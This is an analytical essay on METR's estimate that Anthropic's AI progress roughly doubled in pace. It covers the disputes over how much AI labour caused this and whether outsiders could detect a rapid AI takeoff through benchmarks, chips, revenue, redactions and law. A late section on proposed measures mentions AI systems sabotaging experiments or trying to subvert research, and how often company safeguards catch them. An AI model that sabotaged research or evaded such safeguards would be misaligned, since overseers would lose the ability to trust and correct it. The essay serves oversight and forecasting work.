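Labour uplift measures how much AI helps researchers. How fast AI improves as a result also depends on how much computing power they have and how many of their ideas work. The progress multiplier, which accounts for all three, is how many times faster AI capability improves than it would without AI's help in research.

Estimating the progress multiplier requires data on models that a company uses internally and may never release. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that most details about AI and its risks have come from the companies. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal records.

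### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 members of Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The team also reviewed employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which the team used mostly to analyse the data.

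The team needed a date for each model, including those Anthropic never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) singles out the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. That date puts released and unreleased models on one timeline, and it is roughly when a model can start to speed up research.

METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so its results depend on scores Anthropic recorded. Anthropic could also decline requests for data, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

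### About twice the earlier pace

Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls AECI. METR compared how fast scores rose before and since October 2025. The last column of the table gives each result in months of progress at the earlier pace.

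| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Progress in one year, at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) | 24 months (16 to 36) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 months (18 to 34) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 months |

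The 95% interval covers random error under one method of analysis. The choice of method adds further uncertainty, and at the low end of that range there is hardly any acceleration.

METR offers two explanations for the lower result with all developers, but the published figures are not enough to tell which is right. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so comparing them with other companies' models could understate its progress. If the first explanation is right, 1.4 may be closer to the truth.

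Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept the same pace. The scores of newer, unreleased internal models make that argument much harder to sustain. Including them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, although both figures lie well inside METR's interval.

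*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, gives two other reasons for caution. The model may have used more computing power than the trend predicts, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also optimise more for the benchmarks in its own index, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration over the whole period, which mostly answers the first concern. The second concern remains because METR relied on Anthropic's index.

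### Anthropic's own estimates

Kwa (2026) quotes an April 2026 document in which Anthropic described AI's effect as well short of a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace, and concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

METR also read the private version of that report, which gave a central estimate of just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

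Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up capability progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold if overall capability improves, or looks likely to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this standard, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

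The gap between 1.97 and 2 matters for a company's policy but is almost no evidence about takeoff, because the error in every estimate so far is many times larger than the gap.

### AI's share of the acceleration

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the 80% applies to the pace in autumn 2026 rather than to all of the extra progress over the year.

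If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the progress multiplier is about 1.7, not 2. With an old pace of 1 and a new pace of 2, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and the multiplier is 2 ÷ 1.2. With the 1.4 figure and the same share, it is only about 1.3.

Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, according to Cotra. Others have therefore tried to check the figure indirectly, by working out how much help AI would have to give researchers to double the overall pace.

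### Cotra's conversion

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She starts from a doubled overall pace and calculates the labour uplift it would require.

The first step uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from software progress. Cotra assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so software has to provide all the extra progress. Suppose capability used to rise by two points a month, one from training compute and one from software. To double that rate, software has to contribute three points a month, three times as much as before. If software used to provide two-thirds of the progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

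The second step converts a speed-up in software progress into the labour uplift needed to produce it. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas form in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute follows its previous trend, the labour uplift must be the square of the speed-up. Doubling the speed of progress requires an uplift of 4, and tripling it requires 9.

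The result of this step depends on the form of the equation. Greenblatt's version gives labour a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5, which lowers the range to 3.5–7.4. A low elasticity of substitution would raise it. For example, at an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, no amount of AI labour could make software progress three times as fast without more chips.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests that the uplift needed after several months might be about 10, but she calls this very uncertain and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

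In the simplest growth model, the required labour uplift depends heavily on the length of this period. Suppose software efficiency normally triples every year, the returns parameter *r* is 1, and software progress has been running at 2.5 times its normal pace. Because labour has only half the weight in research input, labour uplift has to be 2.5², or about 6, at the start. After four months, software is 1.7 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. Research input then has to be 1.7 times as large to make up for the harder ideas, so the required uplift triples to about 19. After a full year it is about 170.

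Nobody claims an uplift of 170. If the pace stayed that high for a year, at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong. AI's contribution may have become large only recently, ideas may get harder to find more slowly than the model assumes, or other inputs may also have grown faster. Cotra's figure of 10 fits best with a short period of strong help from AI, which is also how METR describes the year.

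### Is an uplift of 10 plausible?

Cotra finds that 10 agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. These reports are weak support because they share most of the problems METR (2026) found in an earlier Anthropic staff survey. In its May review, METR criticised the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how badly people judge their gains from AI.

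Estimates based on code are much lower. Kwa put labour uplift at about 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026, counting only AI's help with coding. An uplift of 10 in the autumn would require either a fourfold rise in about half a year or substantial help from AI with other work. Newer internal models might account for some of the difference, but the published data do not show this.

Kwa also expected a doubling to need a smaller uplift. Using Greenblatt's weights, he guessed that research and development would go twice as fast at an uplift of about 3.5. This matches the second step of Cotra's calculation for a speed-up of 2. He left out her first and third steps, the first because he was converting labour into the pace of research, not the pace of total capability, which also depends on training compute. Much of the gap between 3.5 and 10 therefore comes from what each of them means by "twice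 as fast".

### Tadepalli's reply

Cotra's second step keeps experiment compute on its old path. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company would have a strong reason to leave that path. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, computing power for testing them becomes more valuable, so the company should buy more or move some from other uses.

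Karthik Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's equation, in which

software progress is proportional to labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵.

If AI multiplies effective labour by some factor and the company increases research compute by the same factor, software progress rises by that factor too. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the increase comes from AI's labour and 45% from the extra compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI's labour and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% still comes from other causes.

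The table shows what it takes to make software progress 2.5 times as fast, leaving aside the growing difficulty of ideas.

| Assumptions | Labour uplift needed | Research compute above its old path |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's equal weights | 6.3 | None |
| Greenblatt's weights, same research compute | 5.3 | None |
| Greenblatt's weights, research compute rises with uplift | 2.5 | 2.5 times |

The choice of weights makes little difference. Nearly all the disagreement comes from whether research compute grew faster than before. If it did, the required uplift equals Kwa's central estimate from code.

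METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because the chips used for experiments are a separate input from those used for a final training run. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. One would expect this if Anthropic can keep adding research compute, but also if AI has made experiments so much more efficient that the company does not need more.

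Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. Chips may be hard to obtain at short notice, and taking them from customers costs revenue. By his equation, AI's labour would account for 80% of the combined effect if research compute rose only about 30% as much as uplift on a logarithmic scale. For an uplift of 4, research compute would rise about 1.5 times instead of four times. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli accepts that rising chip costs would increase AI's share but doubts they rise steeply enough to restore METR's figure.

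*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives Anthropic's first published figures on how it allocates computing power. Anthropic could help settle the question by extending these figures back to 2024, which would show whether research compute departed from its earlier trend when the acceleration began.

### Two meanings of AI's share

METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could both be right. If Anthropic added research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. An estimate of how much slower progress would have been without AI should therefore count both the productivity gain and the added compute.

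For a takeoff driven by software alone, AI's direct contribution is more relevant. Tadepalli's split suggests that AI labour would have made software progress about 1.7 times as fast without additional research compute, compared with 2.5 times with it. With a fixed stock of chips, a company can still move computing power from customers to research, but only until research uses all of it. If research already uses 40% of the chips, moving the rest multiplies research compute by 2.5.

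AI companies can keep buying more chips for longer, but this depends on the wider economy. If much of the recent acceleration came from buying chips, it is weaker evidence for an explosion driven by software alone and fits better with the gradual view.

### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind reported a different result in October 2026, while METR was still working at Anthropic. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment in its organisation. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

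The two companies may differ in how much research they hand over to AI. Their indexes also differ, and an index that stretches or compresses part of the scale can make steady progress look like acceleration or hide a real acceleration. A steady pace does not rule out a contribution from AI, because steady progress requires growing research input and AI may have supplied some of that growth.

Google DeepMind's report still makes it harder to treat Anthropic's doubling as typical. AI writes most of the code at both companies, but only Anthropic has found a large change in the pace of progress, so the share of code written by AI is evidently a poor guide to the progress multiplier.

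Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense of AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains (reported in The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). More frequent releases do not require faster growth in capability, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. "A major factor" could describe a multiplier of either 1.2 or 2. AI's help may have increased in the weeks after the October report, but a new reading of the index would be much better evidence of that than an interview.

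### A jump, a faster pace or a compounding process

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of data cannot show whether the acceleration compounds. The table compares three processes that each produce two years' worth of progress in the first year.

| Process | Total after one year | After two years | After three years |
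|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump worth one year of progress, with the old pace otherwise | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| The pace doubles once and stays there | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The pace keeps rising, by 3.5 times a year | 2 | 9 | 34 |

The totals are in years of progress at the old pace. In the compounding case, progress starts at the old pace and reaches 3.5 times that pace by the end of the first year. By the third year, the processes lead to very different outcomes.

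Careful measurement could distinguish the two cases earlier. If the pace doubled at the start of the year, each half of the year brings a year's worth of progress at the old pace, whereas in the compounding case the first half brings 0.7 years' worth and the second half 1.3. But AECI scores from the whole year narrow the pace only to between 1.5 and 2.8 times the old one, and estimates for each half would rest on fewer models and have wider margins of error. Even with years of data, Epoch AI could not identify the shape of the acceleration on public measures.

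The pace of AI progress has doubled once before without any sign of a feedback loop. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, when AI could do little research itself. METR's comparison period begins at about that point, so Anthropic's recent doubling is in addition to the earlier one. The earlier doubling shows that a new training method can raise the pace of progress for a long time without starting a feedback loop.

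AI's help works differently from a new training method because its effect fades unless the help keeps growing. In the same growth model as before, software efficiency triples every year and *r* is 1. If AI permanently raises research input to 2.5 times what it would otherwise have been, software progress at first runs at 2.5 times the old pace. This falls to 1.25 times after one year and 1.07 times after two, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. The company remains about ten months ahead of where it would have been without the help.

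If AI is the main cause and the pace has stayed high, AI's help must have been increasing, which is some evidence against a one-off gain. It is not yet evidence that the process sustains itself. Anthropic's staff, chips and models all changed during the year, and AI's help could have grown because outside investment paid for better models. A self-sustaining process would keep accelerating without such additions.

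### People still direct the research

Anthropic's doubling happened while people directed the research. Anthropic says "We are not there yet" about AI that can design and develop its own successor. METR's estimate is also limited to well-specified tasks, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. One example of such work is choosing which experiments to run, which AI would have to do if research were automated.

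A given progress multiplier is compatible with opposite outcomes there because, as in the earlier Cobb–Douglas example, it could come from AI doing many research tasks with a low *r* or fewer tasks with a high *r*. One year is also probably too short for the pace to have reached its long-run level.

METR found no obvious bottlenecks, but it looked only one year ahead, so this is weak evidence about how fast takeoff would be. A shortage of experiments might become severe only when AI labour is thousands of times more abundant. Alternatively, people may be the main bottleneck, which full automation would remove.

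The dispute between Cotra and Tadepalli matters for estimating how much of the work people still do. If researchers do every task in sequence and AI finishes its share instantly, an uplift of 10 means that the human part takes a tenth of the time that all the work used to take, and an uplift of 2.5 means that it takes 40%. Cotra's figure therefore puts Anthropic much closer to full automation than Tadepalli's does, and leaves less time for the intermediate stages that the gradual view predicts. But the last tenth could include the judgement that is hardest for AI to learn, and neither calculation covers how long learning it would take.

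## Whether outsiders would see a rapid takeoff

METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to produce its estimate, which still has wide margins of error. Most people who want to know whether a takeoff has begun will never get such access. They can test released models, follow spending and revenue, count published discoveries, and read what companies choose or have to disclose. All of this information reaches them late. A delay of several months does little harm if takeoff is gradual, but a fast takeoff could be over in that time.

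### Models the public cannot use

Employees of AI companies often get a new model before customers do. In its chart of code output, Anthropic marks the start of staff access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Outsiders know the Mythos Preview result only because Anthropic published it, and nobody has audited the figure.

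Staff can also get more out of the same model than outsiders can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that companies run their AI with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. That figure is rough, but tests run with an ordinary user's computing power would miss what the model can do with more.

On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap between unreleased and public models at a single date looks small. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's graph in several ways. Two unreleased models score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 29 points a year.

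The missing models matter more for the slope because several of them date from the months after Mythos arrived. Only scores from those months can be used to tell whether Anthropic's progress jumped once or stayed faster, so the public scores alone couldn't settle the question. dprkay prefers a mixture of the two, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist disputes that internal models were needed to detect Anthropic's faster pace since late 2025. The speedup also appears in Epoch AI's ordinary index, which uses public models. Anthropic's slope on that index roughly doubled and then stayed constant, much as OpenAI's had in 2024 when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's slope did not change in 2024, so each company sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have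 benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

If nostalgebraist is right, outsiders could see the acceleration but misread its cause. METR's account partly fits this, since METR allows for other causes in late 2025, and the public cannot see why it attributes most of the later pace to AI.

### Benchmark scores and release dates

Outsiders might take months to notice that a company's progress had sped up. Suppose its pace doubles overnight from 15 index points a year to 30, and the public gets each model three months after the staff do. The company then gains an extra 1.25 points a month. If models normally score within three points of the trend, it takes more than two months before a new one looks unusual, and another three before the public can test it. Outsiders would notice after five or six months at the earliest, and they would need several more models to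 distinguish a faster pace from a single jump.

The same delay hides more progress when progress is faster. At 15 points a year, the public's best model is about 4 points behind the company's own. At ten times that pace, it is 38 points behind, which is two and a half years of progress at the old rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* similarly argues that if a new model is already helping to build its successor, oversight has to happen between the internal advance and its disclosure.

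Benchmark scores also barely rise once models solve nearly every task, however fast the models improve. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that the benchmarks Anthropic uses are increasingly close to this point.

Companies may also make a released model deliberately worse at AI research. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, which describes measures that limit the model's usefulness for developing frontier language models, such as building training pipelines. At first, these limits took effect without notice to the user. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on such work to judge how close Anthropic was to automating it might have measured the effect of the limits rather than the model's full ability.

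Scores can also overstate what AI systems can do. One study in METR's *Notes* examined AI solutions that passed the tests in a well-known coding benchmark, and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

Outsiders can easily follow release dates but can infer little from them about how fast AI is improving, because competition, safety testing and the supply of chips for customers all affect when a company releases a model. Releases could even become less frequent as progress speeds up. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes the relatively low adoption of Fable 5 as a reason to hold such a model back. A company that found its best model more valuable as a researcher than as a product might release nothing for months and seem to outsiders to have stalled.

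### Chips, staff and revenue

Purchases of computing power are hard to hide, because data centres need land, electricity and billions of dollars. But companies order chips and power long before they use them, so today's construction reflects what managers expected a year or more ago. Outsiders watching construction would also have missed the acceleration at Anthropic, if METR is right that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

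Total purchases also don't show how a company uses its chips. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic put much more computing power into research, and a company can do this without buying chips, by reassigning ones that were serving customers. A busy data centre looks the same from outside and uses about as much electricity either way.

Hiring is even harder to interpret. A falling number of researchers could mean that AI has replaced them, but job cuts might come only after full research automation, or not at all. As long as some of the work needs people, AI can make each of them more valuable, so a company has good reason to recruit while it automates. An Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the company's speed-up.

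Revenue figures are available quickly and are harder to inflate than benchmark scores. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. He attributes this apparent acceleration largely to Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold.

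In an invented example, one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold a year.

| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 1 | 10 | |
| 1 | 31.5 | 10 | 41.5 | 4.2-fold |
| 2 | 110 | 100 | 210 | 5.1-fold |
| 3 | 386 | 1,000 | 1,386 | 6.6-fold |

The total grows faster every year although neither company does.

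Revenue can also understate progress. Customers don't pay for an unreleased model, and a company loses sales when it moves chips from serving customers to research. Flat revenue, such as OpenAI's in the autumn of 2026, could mean that demand has weakened or that the company has moved chips to research it considers more valuable.

### METR's search for faster discovery

If AI were speeding up research in general, discoveries should be coming faster. In a study METR published in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a change of slope around January 2026 in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

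Cybersecurity showed the clearest change. The table gives the number of security flaws that four sources reported and converts the 2026 count into an annual rate.

| Source | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (a file-transfer tool) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times | 46% |
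| Firefox (a web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Counts of reported flaws overstate the increase in those that matter most. The number of more serious flaws generally rose less, and 12 of the 15 flaws that AI users found in cURL were of low severity. Reported flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose only 10%. At Microsoft and Firefox, only a small part of the increase is credited to AI, possibly because finders don't mention using it or because people are searching harder for fear that attackers will use it.

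In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. Researchers posted 743 new combinatorics papers in July 2026, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025, but the count does not show how many contain anything important. Lists of open problems are a better guide, though they are short. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100, and people solved just under two of them a year between 2019 and 2025. In the first part of 2026 they solved two and half of a third, and AI contributed to one of the full solutions and to the half. AI had solved none of the 78 problems on a separate list for computational geometry.

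The third field matters most for takeoff because better algorithms drive software progress. METR followed seven records, including the time needed to train a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of commercial optimisation software. Progress did not clearly accelerate in any of them. AI had set a record for training an image classifier, cutting the time by about 23%, but that was not an unusually large step for the field.

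METR considers this somewhat puzzling and suggests four explanations:

- People may spend far more on using AI to find security flaws than to find better algorithms.
- AI may be worse at discovering algorithms, relative to humans.
- The records may be too poor to show a change.
- Companies may keep their discoveries secret.

Secrecy is the most troublesome explanation for outsiders. A company has reason to hide a better training method because it gives an advantage over rivals, whereas the maintainers of cURL want everyone to install a security fix. Companies do advertise some improvements. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. But if companies usually keep such gains secret, the public record would look flat whether or not research had sped up, so a flat record is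 very weak evidence that it hasn't.

The public record seems to have missed a speedup at Anthropic. In the months when METR's seven records showed no clear change, Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their old pace, by METR's later estimate. Both findings can be right, since the index measures what models can do and the seven records measure efficiency on fixed problems. But an outsider who relied on the August study would have had little reason to expect the November study's result.

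Progress that has long been slow can also speed up abruptly. METR saw no acceleration in efforts to lower the exponent that describes how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. All the improvements since 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. That autumn OpenAI lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large.

### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic publishes more about the automation of its research than companies usually have, but outsiders have had to take much of it on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report and would probably have disagreed without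 it. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative and had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

The public version of the August risk report said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version put the speed-up just below 2 and said it might be higher. According to Chan and Huamani, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration overall and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

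The two statements are consistent, but they give readers very different impressions. "Less than 2" could mean 1.2 or 1.97, and only 1.97 is close to the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

The August report was also out of date when it appeared, because it covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz comments that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier. METR's correction came on 5 November, 16 weeks after the cut-off date. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects most of Anthropic's board, could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

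| When | What the public learned about Anthropic's pace |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Well short of a sustained doubling |
| August | Significantly faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| September | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| Shortly before METR's report | The company "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 5 November | About 2 times as fast, according to METR |

Some outsiders who follow the subject closely and had seen most of the public evidence still expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

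### The redactions

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders would need much of this to estimate the returns parameter *r* or judge how badly a shortage of chips would limit automated research.

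Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's concern is partly justified, because publishing what speeds up research could bring takeoff closer. It applies less to officials who could read the evidence in confidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

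Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. METR has acknowledged that it could lose access in future for criticising redactions, although it did publish the criticism.

### Fourteen proposed measures

Companies could disclose much more without revealing how they train their models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over research and how well people still oversee it. The table lists the measures most relevant to takeoff, with a weakness of each.

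| Measure | Possible sign of automation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power's share of research spending | It rises | Larger experiments or dearer chips have the same effect |
| Division of computing power among activities | More goes to running AI inside the company | More efficient models do the same work with less |
| How researchers spend their time | People do less of the work and check more | They may spend the time saved on unimportant projects |
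| Number of researchers | It falls | Companies may hire more people because AI makes them productive |
| AI's part in major decisions | AI helps to choose research directions | Staff may disagree about how much the AI contributed |
| Actions AI may take without approval | The list gets longer | AI may rarely use its new permissions |
| Computing power needed for a fixed result | It falls faster | The cause may have nothing to do with AI |

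Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures together because each has different weaknesses. If spending shifted towards computing power while researchers spent less time on experiments and AI gained more permissions, higher chip prices alone could not explain all three changes. Some of the data already exist, such as OpenAI's figures on how much of its research computing power goes to AI coding.

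The remaining measures mostly concern oversight. One is how often a company's safeguards catch an AI that researchers have told to sabotage experiments, and another is the number of real attempts by AI to subvert research. Such incidents would matter, but they would not show how fast AI was improving.

Outside groups can use public sources to estimate some of the measures, including the number of researchers and, more roughly, the division of computing power. For sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could conceal a takeoff at a single company. Suppose five companies of equal size each use 20% of their computing power to run AI internally, and one of them raises its share to 80%. The industry average would rise only to 32%, and a modest increase at every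 company could produce the same figure.

### What the law requires

Governments have started to require reports from the companies that build the most capable models. In January 2026, METR published a guide for laboratory staff that covers the rules in California, New York, Illinois and the EU.

California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks from internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of those risks. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so the public does not see them. A company must publish a report on a specific model only when it makes the model available to others.

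New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its amended text closely follows California's law, so it should cover internal use in much the same way. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's law.

The requirements of the EU's AI Act depend more on whether a company puts a model on the market. Developers must notify the European Commission when a model passes a training-compute threshold, which can happen before release. Developers that have signed the Act's code of practice also send the Commission a safety report by the time of release. The Act's preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether that exemption covers an AI that does the research for a company's next product.

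These rules were written to control dangerous models and incidents, and a rapid rise in capability is not necessarily either. A company could comply with California's law without telling the state how much AI speeds up its research. Even if the company did report this, quarterly summaries would be too infrequent. In the earlier growth model, with *r* at 1.4 and a tenfold jump in research input, the whole series of doublings takes two to seven months, so the state would receive one or two summaries in that time, or possibly none.

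### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside assessors work inside the companies, which could shorten the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported it.

Earlier arrangements gave outsiders much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

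| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Power over publication | No veto, but it can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which compares the assessors to the examiners regulators station inside banks. OpenAI set out its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The assessors have access like that of bank examiners but lack their authority, because examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change course, while the assessors are there because the companies invited them.

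Permanent access for assessors would still have helped in 2026. METR published its findings a week after its work at Anthropic ended, so most of the delay came from the eleven weeks of investigation and the time before it began. Assessors who already knew the data could have seen the pace change much earlier, because they could have checked each new internal model when staff started using it and immediately asked researchers what AI had contributed.

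### Could a takeoff stay hidden?

There is a good case that outsiders would notice a takeoff. If it depends on new chips, factories and power stations, as the gradual view tends to assume, it will leave physical evidence that anyone can photograph. Companies will also have a strong reason to sell AI that does most kinds of work, because customers will pay enormous sums for it and a company that refuses to sell it will lose ground to one that does.

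Even a takeoff driven by software alone needs chips, and taking them from customers has visible effects. Suppose a company uses 40% of its chips for research and 60% for customers. Moving 10% of all its chips from customers to research would give researchers 25% more computing power and leave customers with about 17% less. Customers would notice higher prices or tighter limits on use. A much larger shift would practically shut the service down.

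Secrets are also hard to keep in companies with thousands of employees. Anthropic's staff answer informal polls about how much faster AI makes them, and California's law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. Investors also put pressure on companies to disclose. Anthropic's warning that it might soon meet its own threshold came in a filing for a share sale, where it has to describe the risks to its business.

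The case that outsiders could miss a rapid takeoff starts with a speedup that has already happened. METR dates Anthropic's faster pace from October 2025, but the public first saw an outside estimate based on internal data 13 months later. Training compute had not grown unusually fast. Customers might have noticed tighter limits on use, but rising demand causes those too. Public hints, such as the higher scores of released models and Anthropic's own statements, were compatible with anything from a modest gain to a doubling.

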